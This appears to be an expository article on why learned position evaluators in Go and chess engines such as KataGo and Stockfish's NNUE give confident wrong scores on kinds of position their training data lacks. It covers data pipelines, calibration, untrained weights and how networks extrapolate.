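# Confident errors of learned evaluators on kinds of position missing from their training data

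## Learned evaluators and the data they are trained on

A learned evaluator is a function, usually a neural network, that assigns a value to a position using what it learned from training data instead of written rules. It can be badly wrong while reporting high confidence. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent to beat KataGo, which was then the strongest publicly available Go program. When KataGo lost to this opponent, it typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the opponent captured a large ring of its stones.

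When a learned evaluator is confidently wrong about a position, the suspected cause is its training data. If the data contain few or no examples of that kind of position, training does little to constrain the network's value for it, but the network still outputs a number. Game engines are good for studying this problem because their evaluators are easy to describe and the rules of the game eventually determine whether an evaluation was right.

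### Hand-written evaluation

An engine chooses moves by looking ahead, and it can rarely look ahead to the end of the game. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, did the arithmetic: with about 30 legal moves at each turn and a game of 40 moves a side, a complete analysis from the starting position would run to some 10^120 lines of play. So the engine stops early and applies an evaluation function, which takes a position (in a board game, the board and the side to move) and returns a number for how good it is. A perfect function would return +1 for a won position, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, and an engine that had one would need to look only a single move ahead. Nobody knows a simple function of that kind for chess. Shannon offered an approximation, which apart from a term for the king comes to

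f = 9ΔQ + 5ΔR + 3ΔB + 3ΔN + ΔP − 0.5ΔW + 0.1ΔM

Each Δ is White's count minus Black's. Q, R, B, N and P stand for queens, rooks, bishops, knights and pawns, W is the sum of the doubled, backward and isolated pawn counts, and M is the number of legal moves. If White has an extra rook, Black has an extra knight, and White has one more weak pawn and ten more legal moves, the formula gives 5 − 3 − 0.5 + 1 = +2.5. The score is in pawns, but engines often use hundredths of a pawn, called centipawns.

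Strong engines kept this form for decades. The 2016 version of Stockfish, a leading open-source chess engine, still multiplied a long list of hand-chosen features by tuned weights and added up the results (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

Hand-written formulas make confident mistakes too. Shannon thought that a counterexample probably existed for any chess principle, and his own formula fails halfway through an exchange of queens, when it puts White nine points ahead for the one move before Black recaptures. He therefore restricted the formula to quiet positions and left captures in progress to the search. He could name this condition in advance because he had written the formula's terms himself.

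### Evaluation learned from labels

To train an evaluator, a developer collects positions, labels each one with the value the network should reproduce, and has an optimiser adjust the network's parameters until its outputs are close to the labels. The labels usually come from game results or search scores.

AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that Silver and colleagues introduced, learns to evaluate positions from the results of games it plays against itself, a procedure called self-play. It scores each finished game as z = +1 for a win, 0 for a draw or −1 for a loss. Training reduces (z − v)² for positions from those games, where v is the network's evaluation of the position. The mean result gives the smallest average squared error, so v approximates the expected outcome from that position. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) calls the part of the network that produces v the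 value head. The network also has a policy head, which gives a probability for each possible next move. KataGo has the same two heads, and its value head estimates the chance of winning.

The argument that v approximates the expected outcome holds only for the kinds of position in the training data. Positions of a kind that self-play never produces don't contribute to the training loss, so the network extrapolates their values from the positions it was trained on.

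Stockfish learns from scores instead. Its evaluator is an NNUE ("efficiently updatable neural network"), a design that Yu Nasu introduced for shogi (Japanese chess) in 2018. Lombardo (2024) built one from scratch in *Feature set analysis for chess NNUE networks* and explains why it is fast. In a basic version, the board becomes 768 on-or-off inputs, one for each combination of square, piece type and colour. A move switches only a few of them, so the engine adjusts the first layer's running sums instead of recomputing them in full. The remaining layers are small enough to run on an ordinary processor.

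Lombardo first tried datasets of hundreds of millions of positions, found them too small, and moved to 48.4 billion that Stockfish had scored. Training does not compare raw scores. It first turns both the label and the output, here written s, into a win rate,

W(s) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(s − a)/b))

with a = 1.28 and b = 297.21 fitted to the data, so that a score of 300 corresponds to winning about 73% of the time. The quantity to reduce is then the average of |W(label) − W(output)| raised to the power 2.6.

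When Stockfish added an NNUE in August 2020, its developers put the gain at more than 80 Elo. Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players' ratings predicts the score of a match between them. In one test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest. That is 63% of the points, or about 93 Elo. In 2024, Stockfish 16.1 dropped the hand-written evaluation. Stockfish 19, released in 2026, uses hundreds of billions of training positions, and their labels come from another learned evaluator, a network from Leela Chess Zero (an open-source engine modelled on AlphaZero) that rescored all of them.

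That accuracy comes with a drawback in positions that hardly ever arise. If White has three extra queens, Shannon's formula adds 27 to White's score. This is crude, but the formula counts each queen as 9 however strange the position. A network has no such term. It may have learned something equivalent from ordinary positions, or it may have learned a pattern that matches piece counting on those positions but differs from it elsewhere. Its score on the training data doesn't show which it learned.

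### Two kinds of search

An engine rarely chooses a move from the evaluator's score alone. In minimax search, it assumes that each side picks what is best for itself. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. After Black's best replies, White's moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. Alpha-beta search reaches the same answer with less computation because it skips a move's remaining replies once one reply shows that the move is worse than another already examined. Stockfish uses alpha-beta with many other shortcuts, and Stockfish 18 could search over 500 million positions per second on the fastest hardware.

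AlphaZero and KataGo use Monte Carlo tree search, which extends the tree one line at a time. The search follows each line from the current position, favouring moves with few visits, a high probability from the policy head and a high average value. The network evaluates the position at the end of the line, and the search uses that value to update the average for each move along the line. After the search, the program uses the visit counts to choose its move. AlphaZero searched 80,000 chess positions per second, against 70 million for Stockfish at the time, so it relied far more on each evaluation.

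With either method, the evaluator has to judge many positions that no sensible player would allow. For example, a line in which one side throws away its queen needs a score before the engine can reject it. The evaluator is therefore used on positions in the search tree as well as those that appear on the board.

### Coverage and confidence

The training distribution is how often each kind of position occurs in the training data. Coverage is how fully the data include the kinds of position the evaluator will have to judge, and a coverage gap is a kind with no or almost no examples. In chess, lopsided positions, where one side has far more material than the other, are a frequent candidate for a coverage gap.

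A gap in the training data does no harm unless the evaluator is used on positions that fall in it. This can happen through distribution shift, a difference between the inputs in training and the inputs in use. An engine that analyses only grandmaster games could misjudge positions with three extra queens for years without anyone noticing. If its owner starts giving opponents a queen's head start, the network has to evaluate a different mix of positions, and the error begins to matter.

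An output's confidence is the degree of certainty it expresses. For a win probability, this means how close it is to 0 or 1. An evaluator is calibrated if its probabilities match actual frequencies, so that a side rated at 80% goes on to win in 80% of such positions. A single loss from a position rated at 99% is not evidence of a fault, since even with a calibrated evaluator the favored side loses about one such game in a hundred. For an evaluator that gives probabilities, a confident failure is a kind of position where the outputs are near 0 or 1 but the actual win rate is far from them.

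A win probability is also easy to misread as a measure of how reliable the evaluator's estimate is. A network may output 50% because its training data contained thousands of similar positions, half of which were won, or because it happens to compute that number for a board unlike anything in the data. The output is the same in both cases, so even a moderate probability does not show that the network lacked relevant training data, though a wrong 50% usually does less damage than a wrong 99%.

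Other evaluators return a single number with no error bar, such as +6.00 pawns, so how certain the score seems depends on how people and programs read it. According to the Stockfish FAQ, the engine's developers have tied its scale to results, so that +1.00 now means a 50% chance of winning against an equally strong opponent, and 0.00 means equal winning chances for both sides and a nearly certain draw. Read this way, 0.00 is as strong a claim as a large score. A confident failure here is a score that is far from the truth, in either direction, but looks the same as a reliable one. The scale also has its own training distribution, because the developers fitted it to games Stockfish played against itself at one time limit. That fit gives little assurance about positions that such games do not reach.

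An evaluator can be well calibrated overall and still be confidently wrong about a kind of position missing from its training data. Suppose it gives one side a 99% chance of winning in each of a large set of positions, and one in a thousand of these is of a missing kind in which that side always loses. If that side wins 99% of the other positions, it wins 0.999 × 0.99, or 98.9%, of the whole set, and the evaluator looks almost perfect on a calibration chart.

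### Why average error hides a gap

Error averages behave in the same way. Divide all positions into kinds r. Let p(r) be the share of kind r in the training data, q(r) its share in use, and e(r) the evaluator's average error on it. Then

error in training = Σ p(r) e(r)

error in use = Σ q(r) e(r)

The evaluator is the same in both lines, and so are its errors. Only the weights change. Take one kind that makes up 0.1% of the data and 20% of use, with an error of 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and let the error everywhere else be 0.02:

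| | Missing kind | Everything else | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 0.001 × 0.4 = 0.0004 | 0.999 × 0.02 = 0.01998 | about 0.020 |
| Use | 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08 | 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.016 | 0.096 |

The error in use is almost five times the error in training. A developer who looked only at the training error would see 0.0204, compared with 0.0200 for a network without the fault. Even if the error on the missing kind rose to 1, the worst possible, the training error would reach only 0.0210. Testing on positions held back from the same data does not make the fault easier to detect, because each kind of position has the same weight p(r) there.

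With two kinds of position, the difference between the two averages is the change in the missing kind's share multiplied by its excess error, here 0.199 × 0.38 = 0.076. The difference is close to zero if the network judges the missing kind about as well as the other kind, or if the missing kind almost never comes up.

The example uses the plain size of the error, but squaring gives large errors more weight. If every error had exactly the size given above, the missing kind would account for 29% of the squared error in training, and for about 70% with Lombardo's exponent of 2.6. A kind that makes up one position in a thousand can therefore still affect training strongly, even though it barely changes the plain average. At one in a million, its share drops below 1% with either exponent, and at zero it has no effect, so developers should worry most about kinds of position that are nearly absent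 from the training data.

Match results have the same weakness. An Elo rating is an average over games, and the Stockfish FAQ notes that it depends on the opponents and the set of starting positions. An engine that would play some kind of position badly loses no Elo for it if that kind of position never arises in those games.

An opponent who knows about a gap can also choose q(r). By steering every game into positions of the missing kind, the opponent pushes that kind's share towards 1 and the error in use towards 0.4. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes this as the distance between average-case and worst-case performance, and studies Go partly because the average-case play of Go AIs is so far above human level. No average over p(r) measures the worst case. To find it, someone has to identify the kind r and test the evaluator on it separately.

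## How whole kinds of position go missing from training data

Chess programmers do not usually decide to leave out lopsided positions. They build a dataset in stages: they choose starting positions, have an engine play games from them, end the games at some point, and discard positions that make poor training examples. Every stage has a sensible purpose, and every stage changes the mix. Suppose a fraction s₁(r) of the positions of kind r gets through the first stage, s₂(r) through the next, and so on. The kind's share of the finished data is then proportional to

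p₀(r) × s₁(r) × s₂(r) × …

where p₀(r) is its share before any selection. The losses multiply, so three stages that each keep a tenth of a kind make it a thousand times rarer relative to positions that pass untouched. If one stage keeps none of it, giving the kind extra weight later has no effect, because there is nothing left to weight.

Most published settings come from forum posts by people who write engines. Tan and Watkinson Medina (2024), in *Study of the Proper NNUE Dataset*, say that how to make such datasets is poorly understood and poorly documented. Jonathan Rosenthal, a programmer, replied to Kelsey in *Best practices for NNUE training data generation?* that, as far as he knew, the only certain thing was that more data tends to be better than less. Many of these settings are therefore habits that worked for somebody but haven't been tested in controlled experiments.

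### Starting positions

An engine that always picks its best move will repeat the same games if it starts from the same position each time. Standard openings add some variety, but an engine developer who posts as Witek advised against them in *Generating your own datasets* (2023) because they are balanced and repetitive. Strong play from a balanced start rarely leads to positions where one side has already lost a queen while most other pieces are still on the board.

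Developers therefore often begin with random legal moves. Colin Jenkins, in *Thoughts on "Zero" training of NNUEs* (2024), used 10 random plies for a hobby engine (a ply is one move by one side). Witek played 4 to 12 random moves from shuffled starting arrangements, and welcomed the fact that some of these openings are already won or lost. In *NNUE training set generation*, Connor McMonigle told Apostol that 4 plies was typical. After five random moves by each side, one side will sometimes have lost a queen, but seldom a queen and both rooks, so this method produces moderate advantages more often than huge ones.

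*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes an AlphaZero-style program trained for 2.5 days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. Half of its games begin after zero to eight random plies. The other half restart from archived positions of earlier games. The archive favours positions where the search found several plausible moves and leaves out those already decided or close to the end of a game. This saves computing time for undecided positions, but it also means half the games start from positions where neither side is winning easily.

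### Strong play on both sides

After the opening, the engine plays both sides as well as its search budget allows, and it seldom gives away a queen. Its search still has to score such blunders, but the pipeline normally records only positions that occur on the board. *Giraffe* (2015), an account of an early chess engine with a neural evaluator, points out that very unequal positions are rare among these.

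Developers want competent play because the result of a game is a useful label only if the players can win won positions. In Jenkins's first rounds of training, the networks could not checkmate with a king and rook against a king, so some won positions went into the data as draws. Weak play reaches more kinds of position but gives them bad labels. Still, the play doesn't need to be very strong. Witek said developers commonly search 10,000 positions or fewer per move, and Rosenthal mentioned direct evidence that better play does not always give better training data.

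A program that learns from scratch plays badly at first, so its early games should be full of lost queens. These positions do not stay in the data for long. Braun's program keeps recent positions in a buffer that grows from 600,000 towards 20 million, and new positions overwrite the oldest. The buffer starts small so that the weakest play is overwritten quickly. By the end, the run had produced 209 million positions and the buffer held 16 million. The positions drawn for training were about two hours old on average, in a 60-hour run. The network may have learned something about missing queens on the first day, but by the last day the data would have contained little to keep that knowledge accurate.

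Strong play limits where the pieces stand as well as the material balance. Kings stay near their castled squares while many pieces remain. A contributor to the thread with Jenkins's settings gave the example of a king on f6, in the middle of the board. Many NNUE designs have separate inputs for each square the king can occupy, so if the king is never on f6 in the data, the weights for that square get no training. Positions that the network misjudges can also go missing, because ordinary tree search seldom visits moves the network rates poorly. *Search-contempt* (2025) tries to correct this.

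Developers also share data, and so they share its gaps. McMonigle wrote in 2021 that the latest Stockfish network had trained on nearly raw data from Leela Chess Zero, with some of Stockfish's own self-play mixed in. If Leela's games never reach some kind of position, adding more of them will not fill the gap.

### Games that stop early

Once one side is far ahead, playing on takes time and rarely changes the result. A program can resign, or the software running the match can adjudicate by stopping the game and awarding the win. Jenkins's engine adjudicated when the score reached 2000 for either side. If that is in centipawns, it is an advantage of 20 pawns, more than two queens. It corresponds to winning 99.9% of the time by Lombardo's conversion.

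Adjudication removes the rest of the game, including the positions where the advantage would have grown to three or four queens. It also removes any evidence that the engine was wrong to see a large advantage. In some positions the side with much less material can force stalemate or hold a fortress, a defensive set-up that the stronger side cannot break. If the engine scores such a position at 2000, the software records a win, and the next network learns the same mistake from a label that looks like a real result.

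To guard against this, Braun's program picks 20% of games in advance and never resigns in them. It uses these games to measure how often a resignation would have been wrong. It accepts a resignation threshold only if there are at least 100 test cases and the upper confidence bound on the share of wrong resignations is at most 2.5%. The no-resignation games also keep some late, one-sided positions in the data, at roughly a fifth of their natural frequency. But the 2.5% limit applies to an average, so a threshold can pass even if every resignation in a rare type of fortress is wrong.

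Other datasets contain a smaller share of finished games. *Stoofvlees Training Data* describes the data behind the winner of the 2023 and 2024 World Computer Chess Championships. It lists two files of games played to completion, with no resignation or early adjudication. These files total about 4.3 gigabytes, while the two main files are 109 and 120 gigabytes. According to the description, long endgames and drawn games are under-represented.

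In an earlier version of Braun's program, very long endgames were filling the data with noisy positions, so Braun excluded the late part of long games from the main training targets and gave those moves a shallower search. The network then often failed to finish won games before the move limit. Games that hit the limit had no result to use as a label, so the program labeled the whole game with the score from a shallow search near its end. Those poor labels made the network worse at finishing games, and more games hit the limit.

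At the worst point, about one ply in seven was ineligible for training. Between 27% and 32% of games reached the limit, and 36–38% of the positions added to the data had a label from an unfinished game. Only late positions were missing, but positions as early as the openings had bad labels. The program recovered after Braun restored fully searched endgames, ran a full search at the cutoff and changed several other settings. Braun did not separate the effects of these changes, so the recovery does not show how much the missing positions alone contributed.

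### Quiet positions and limits on the score

Developers next filter the recorded positions. Shannon had already restricted his formula to quiet positions, and most NNUE developers apply a similar rule to training data. Witek discards positions in which a king is in check or the move played was a capture or promotion. If a knight is about to win a rook, material can be level while the search score favors one side. A small network would have to calculate the tactic to match that score.

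Tan and Watkinson Medina worked with xiangqi (Chinese chess) and give a precise version of the rule. Let E be the existing evaluator's score for a position without any search. They keep the position only if no king is in check and

|E − Q| ≤ 60 and |E − N| ≤ 70

in centipawns. Q is the score after a quiescence search, which follows captures until the position settles, and N is the score from an ordinary minimax search. With unstable positions in the data, they report, training sometimes failed to converge, and the resulting engine might sacrifice pieces for no reason. They give no figures for this comparison.

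The filter removes more lopsided positions than one might expect. A side with several extra queens can often force mate within a few moves. Engines score a forced mate far above any count of material, so if the search finds one, N is far from E and the filter discards the position. The filter also discards positions that the old evaluator misjudged, because its mistakes make E differ from N just as tactics do. It therefore removes some of the positions from which a new evaluator had most to learn. By contrast, according to another reply to Apostol, Stockfish developers trained their best networks at that time partly on a file of positions chosen because the evaluator and the search disagreed, which they called the "wrong" file.

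Witek also discards positions with scores above a large threshold, such as 2000 centipawns. McMonigle's reason for not wanting many extremely unbalanced positions was that the search cuts such lines off almost at once. If White already has a level continuation, it makes no difference whether another move leaves White 20 pawns behind or 40. This argument holds as long as the network still gives those positions a very bad score. But the filter removes the examples from which the network would have learned to do so, and if it scores one of those positions as level, the search will not cut it off.

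Another of Witek's filters removes positions from drawn games if many moves have passed since the last capture or pawn move. In some of these positions, one side is ahead in material but cannot make progress. Without them, the data make a material lead look more reliable than it is.

### When only the exceptions remain

A kind of position can remain in the training data after all these steps and still mislead the network if the remaining examples are not typical. Strong players rarely lose a queen by accident, and when they do, they usually resign soon afterwards. They sacrifice a queen when they see that it wins. In a collection of their games, being a queen down may therefore correlate with winning.

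Some invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose that experts have 100,000 chances to enter a position a queen down, and that 2,000 of these positions are winning because of an attack while 98,000 are losing. The experts play half of the winning ones and one in a thousand of the losing ones:

| | Available | Chosen by experts |
|---|---|---|
| Winning | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Losing | 98,000 | 98 |
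| Share winning | 2% | 91% |

All the labels in the right-hand column are correct. A network that learned only "a queen down wins 91% of the time" would fit this part of its data well but be wrong about almost every queen lost in a search. Collecting ten times as many expert games would not change the 91%. Training moves the network towards the wrong value here, whereas it has no examples to learn from when a kind of position is missing entirely.

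Selection by experts changes the average value of positions that share a feature, such as a missing queen, but not the correct value of any single position. Because the network takes in the whole board, it can learn that the attack is what wins, and a network that learned every value exactly would be right about the lost queens too. But a network that relies on the missing queen instead of the attack will absorb the bias, and with only 98 losing examples against 1,000 winning ones, training does little to teach it the difference.

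A quiet filter can add to the problem by removing half-finished exchanges, like the one Shannon's formula scored wrongly. Real sacrifices then make up a larger share of the remaining positions with a queen missing.

*Giraffe* describes an earlier engine, Falcon, whose developer tuned it on one position from each of 10,000 grandmaster games. Falcon's training set treated every position as White's move, which produced more material imbalances than such games normally contain. This is indirect evidence that imbalances are scarce in expert games, but it does not show how the few that occur affect a network.

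### Narrow and broad data

Tan and Watkinson Medina recommend a specific mix. Half of the positions should favour the side to move and half the other side. At least 50% should have scores within 100 centipawns of zero, and at least 40% should fall outside that range. They warn that an engine trained only on level positions would give away two rooks and still score the game as equal, though this is an illustration rather than a measured result. Their trained network won 65% of its games against the hand-written evaluator it replaced, but they did not train another without the unbalanced positions for comparison. A dataset could also meet the 40% rule without covering large advantages, even if neither side was ever more than two pawns ahead.

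Their way of collecting positions helps more than the percentages. They started with 44,000 grandmaster games and 30,000 engine games, and tried every legal move from every position, not just the move played. A move that leaves a rook hanging adds nothing to the data, because the quiet filter rejects the resulting position. But when a game position comes halfway through an exchange, any move that fails to recapture can leave a quiet position with one side a piece down, so some ordinary, losing imbalances enter the data.

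Boige, Boumaza and Scherrer (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play*, state the general trade-off. Value iteration solves a game by giving every position a provisional value and then repeatedly updating each one from the positions a single move away:

V_new(s) = max over moves a of [R(s, a) − γ V_old(s′)]

Here s′ is the position after move a, R is the reward if the move ends the game, and γ discounts later results. The minus sign is there because V_old(s′) is the value for the opponent, who moves next. In a small game, a computer can update the value of every position. In a larger one, it has to train a network on a sample of positions, and the values improve only on the kinds of position in that sample. Boige and colleagues note that a narrow sample may miss strategically important positions, while a broad one chosen without guidance may consist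 mostly of irrelevant positions.

They compromised on self-play with frequent random moves. After trying several rates, they settled on choosing a random move 30% of the time in both Connect Four and the connection game Hex, on a 7×7 board. This would ruin many chess datasets because, as Witek warned, random moves in the middle of a game spoil its result as a label. In value iteration, the label comes from the best available move even when the program plays a different one, so a random blunder leads to a new position without corrupting the label of the position before it.

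The trained networks had smaller value errors than AlphaZero-style networks trained on the same number of positions, as measured against perfect solvers in both games. The two methods differ in both labels and sampling, so the result cannot be attributed to broader data alone. A single random move can lose a queen, but random moves will almost never produce a strategy that needs ten precise moves in a row. Boige and colleagues suggest that better sampling might find rare strategies that their self-play could miss.

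## What a network outputs where it has no data

The training loss depends only on the training positions, so two networks that agree on all of those have the same loss, even if they disagree completely elsewhere. Take an evaluator with a single input x, the material difference in pawns. Its training data run from −3 to +3, and each label is equal to x. The function

f(x) = x − c · max(0, x − 4)

fits every label exactly for any value of c, because the second term is zero until x passes 4. At x = 9 it returns 9 − 5c, which is 9 if c = 0 and −1 if c = 2. Training can't choose between these. To update c, the optimiser multiplies each training error by max(0, x − 4), which is zero every time, so c keeps its initial value. The exception is training with weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each step and would pull c towards zero.

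Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025), in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation*, prove a general version of this. A network can reach the lowest possible training loss and still give an arbitrarily large output at some input. Any regularity inside a coverage gap must therefore come from the architecture, the initial weights or the training procedure. In practice, outputs there are fairly regular. They may depend on weights that training never changed, continue the trend at the edge of the data, or fall back to roughly the average label.

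### Weights that never moved

The constant c has a close counterpart in NNUE. Lombardo's basic version has one input for each piece on each square. The first Stockfish networks used a larger set called HalfKP, in which every input also includes a king's square, so one input might stand for "own king on g1, enemy queen on d5". The Chessprogramming wiki gives the number of inputs as 64 × (64 × 10 + 1) = 41,024. Each of the 64 king squares has one input for each of ten kinds of non-king piece on each of 64 squares, plus one input left over from shogi. The network encodes the board twice, once around each king, and cp4space's *The neural network of the Stockfish chess engine* (2021) calls these encodings the two kings' worldviews.

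Each input has 256 weights. Ronald de Man, who ported the network to another engine, explains in *Stockfish NNUE* that the first layer adds up the weights of the active inputs and a set of biases. For one king's half of the encoding,

h = b + Σ w(k, p, s)

where k is the king's square and the sum runs over every piece p and its square s. An inactive input adds nothing to h, so its weights get no update. In the earlier example of a king that is never on f6 in the data, this leaves 641 × 256 = 164,096 weights at their initial values.

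Suppose the king then reaches f6 when the network is in use. Every term in its half of the encoding comes from untrained weights. These usually start as small random numbers and partly cancel, so h ends up near b, its value for a board with no pieces. The half built around the enemy king still has trained weights for the same pieces. The later layers have to combine a normal half with a nearly empty one, a pairing that never occurred in training, and it is hard to predict how large the error will be.

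In real data, the missing inputs are more often combinations. Kings reach f6 in many endgames, so the data will train the weights for pawns when the king is on f6. But the data will contain far fewer positions with a king on f6 and an enemy queen, two rooks and several minor pieces still on the board.

In the thread *Thoughts on "Zero" training of NNUEs*, an engine author recommended at least a couple of billion training positions. More positions help with rare inputs but not with absent ones. Engines can also merge king squares into groups that share weights. H G Muller suggested in the same thread that this works in chess because a king never visits some areas while its safety still matters much. He doubted that it would suit shogi, where players often chase kings all over the board. The input set named in Stockfish's *nnue architecture*, HalfKAv2_hm, merges squares in pairs by mirroring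 the board left to right, so a king on c6 also trains the weights for f6.

Stockfish's trainer can also share learning across all king squares. It adds "virtual" inputs, which stand for a piece and its square without the king. During training, the effective weight is w(k, p, s) + v(p, s). Every position with that piece on that square updates v, wherever the king is:

gradient of v(p, s) = Σ over k of the gradient of w(k, p, s)

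According to Stockfish's *Features*, the trainer initialises the real weights as usual and the virtual ones at zero, then merges the two when it writes the finished network file. The engine therefore does no extra work during play. Programmers call this a factorised feature set.

The virtual input gives an unseen king square part of the weight learned on the others. Suppose the correct weight for a queen is 9 wherever the king is, the data cover two king squares equally, and all weights start at zero. Under plain gradient descent, the virtual input's weight v always changes by as much as the two squares' own weights w combined. Training stops when w + v = 9, with w = 3 and v = 6. A third king square, absent from the data, has w = 0, so it gets 6, where without the virtual input it would get 0. If the data cover ten king squares, an unseen one gets 90/11, or about 8.2. Other optimisers divide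 the weight differently between w and v and may leave the unseen square with less.

The virtual inputs cannot supply information specific to f6. Their weights come from training positions where the king was mostly safe, so the network would count an enemy queen's material value but could fail to account for the danger it poses to a king in the middle of the board.

Extra material by itself is less likely to involve untrained weights. If White has three queens, each activates an input whose weights may have been trained on positions with a single queen on that square, though the size of the sum is new.

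### Straight lines

Most theory about sums beyond the training range concerns ReLU networks, in which each hidden unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the unit's inputs. Along any direction, the output of such a network consists of finitely many straight pieces, so it eventually becomes a straight line. This does not determine where that line begins or what its slope is.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, proved a more precise result for a two-layer ReLU network with squared loss. They worked in an idealised setting called the neural tangent kernel regime, with infinite width, suitably scaled random initial weights and infinitesimal training steps. Along any direction v from the origin, the slope of the output approaches a constant β, which depends on v and the training data:

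| [f((t + h)v) − f(tv)] / h − β | < ε, once t is of order 1/ε

Halving the remaining error in the slope therefore takes at most about twice the distance.

Real networks straightened out faster than this. Xu and colleagues trained networks with two or four layers on quadratic, cosine, square-root and absolute-value functions of up to eight inputs. They tested over 2,000 combinations of data and settings. For each combination, they picked 5,000 random directions, took about 100 outputs along each direction from the edge of the training data outwards, and fitted a straight line to them. They report in their main text that R² (1 for a perfect line) was always above 0.99, but in their appendix they report this for more than 96% of results. By either figure, most outputs became nearly straight as soon as the training data ended.

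A straight continuation is correct only if the true function is also straight. The networks failed outside their training data on the quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. With suitable settings, they succeeded on the sum of absolute values, which is straight in every direction from zero.

In the same idealised setting, a network trained on a linear function is guaranteed to learn it everywhere, given enough data and a training distribution that includes points in every direction from the origin. With d inputs, as few as 2d well-chosen examples are enough, one each way along d perpendicular axes. Experiments were consistent with this result, as errors outside the training data were much larger when that data held one input at a constant 0.1 or kept some inputs always positive.

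Chess data can easily break this condition. If the players always have equal numbers of queens, the input for queen difference is always zero, and the data do not determine what an extra queen is worth. Expert games can break it too, since they contain few positions in which one side is missing a queen and has no attack. Xu and colleagues give a similar example of photographs in which camels appear only in deserts.

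Later experiments support the straight-line result for plain ReLU networks and show that a small design change removes it. Ziomek and colleagues trained two-layer networks of width 128 on a sine curve, a line and a parabola, with five random starts each. Outside the data, the plain networks' outputs continued the local trend and grew without limit. When they added a single layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard mean and spread, the outputs levelled off. They also prove that, in infinitely wide networks, one such step keeps the expected output bounded for any training set, although the bound grows with the number of training examples and can be very loose. A bounded output isn't necessarily correct, and on the straight line the plain networks were more accurate.

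The theorem of Xu and colleagues covers only ReLU, and Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, warn against extending it by intuition. They measured a GELU network whose output grew in both directions, though one might expect it to flatten in one of them because GELU is a smoothed ReLU that approaches a straight line on one side and zero on the other.

Another of their experiments helps explain why bends rarely appear beyond the data. They fitted x² with ReLU networks of 12 hidden units, each of which can contribute at most one bend. As the number of training points rose from 5 to 150, the error fell from 0.399 to 0.052, but the number of usable bends rose only from 10 to 12. More data mainly moved the bends to better places. There are no labels past the last training point, so placing a bend there does not reduce the training error.

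### Falling back to the average

Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found what looks like the opposite. As inputs became less like the training data, the networks' outputs tended to move towards a constant. That constant was close to what they call the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimises the training loss if the network ignores its input. For squared loss, it is the mean label.

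The researchers tested eight datasets, seven of images and one of written reviews, with three loss functions and both convolutional and transformer networks. To measure how unfamiliar a test set was, they trained a simple model to distinguish it from the training data. The score was 0.5 if the model could not tell the two apart and 1 if it always could. The higher this score, the closer the outputs were to the constant. The result for the reviews is weaker because, to enlarge the shift, the researchers kept only the unfamiliar reviews that were misclassified. Networks tend to give less confident outputs on examples they misclassify, so this selection could have produced part of the drift toward the constant.

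Their explanation is that each layer's weights respond mainly to a few directions. Features from familiar inputs line up with those directions, and features from unfamiliar inputs line up less well, so they come out smaller after multiplication by the weights. This repeats at each layer until little is left near the output except the biases, which are the same for every input. In the networks they examined, the biases alone produced approximately the optimal constant. They also prove that the output can shrink in this way for deep ReLU networks in a two-class problem, with inputs of length at most 1.

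The limit on length helps reconcile this with the straight-line result. Xu and colleagues move outwards along a ray, which makes the same input larger. Kang and colleagues mostly use blurred, noisy or redrawn pictures, whose pixels stay in the normal range but form unfamiliar patterns. A ReLU network without biases satisfies f(αx) = αf(x) for any positive α, so doubling an input doubles the output however strange the input is. If this carries over to games, the output should continue its trend when a position has more of something the network already measures, and should be closer to the average when the pieces are arranged in an unfamiliar way. This is a guess, since neither team tested a game evaluator.

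The exceptions that Kang and colleagues report also suggest that the kind of unfamiliarity matters. They trained networks to estimate age from photographs of faces. Blurring the photographs moved the estimates towards the constant, but adding speckled noise raised them and moved them away from it, perhaps because the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. The noise also made the features inside the network grow instead of shrink. Features also grew for images of digits that the researchers had altered to fool a classifier. Extra queens could have a similar effect if a network has features that respond strongly to winning material.

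For a game evaluator, the average label is usually close to an even score. In self-play, a decisive game contributes roughly equal numbers of positions labelled +1, with the winner to move, and −1, with the loser to move. Tan and Watkinson Medina's recommended mix, half favouring each side, has the same effect. An evaluator that falls back to the average would therefore score a hopeless position as about equal.

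Whether the average is a cautious answer depends on the labels. Kang and colleagues trained a network to predict the payoff for naming one of ten image classes, with +1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. The average payoff for naming any given class is (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5, so a network that falls back to the averages abstains. In their tests, the network abstained more often on unfamiliar images. A chess evaluator cannot abstain, so the search uses its fallback of 0.00 like any other score.

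### Clipped units and the piece-square term

Stockfish's NNUE does not use plain ReLU units. Its hidden units clip their values at both ends:

clip(z) = min(max(z, 0), 1)

The engine stores the result as an integer from 0 to 127. Once z passes 1, a further increase changes nothing. If the input keeps growing in one direction, every unit eventually stops changing, and the output of the hidden layers levels off. The sub-networks in Stockfish 14 end in 32 such units, so for any board at all the output of those layers lies between

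bias + (sum of the negative weights) and bias + (sum of the positive weights)

The straight-line theorem does not apply to clipped units. The closest evidence comes from tests by Xu and colleagues on networks that use tanh, an S-shaped function that also flattens at both ends. These networks extrapolated well if the true function was itself a tanh and the training range was wide enough, but not for other functions. If an evaluator's training data contain only modest advantages, training only requires its clipped units to respond to advantages up to the largest of them. The hidden layers may then give almost the same output for a lead of 10 pawns as for a lead of 30.

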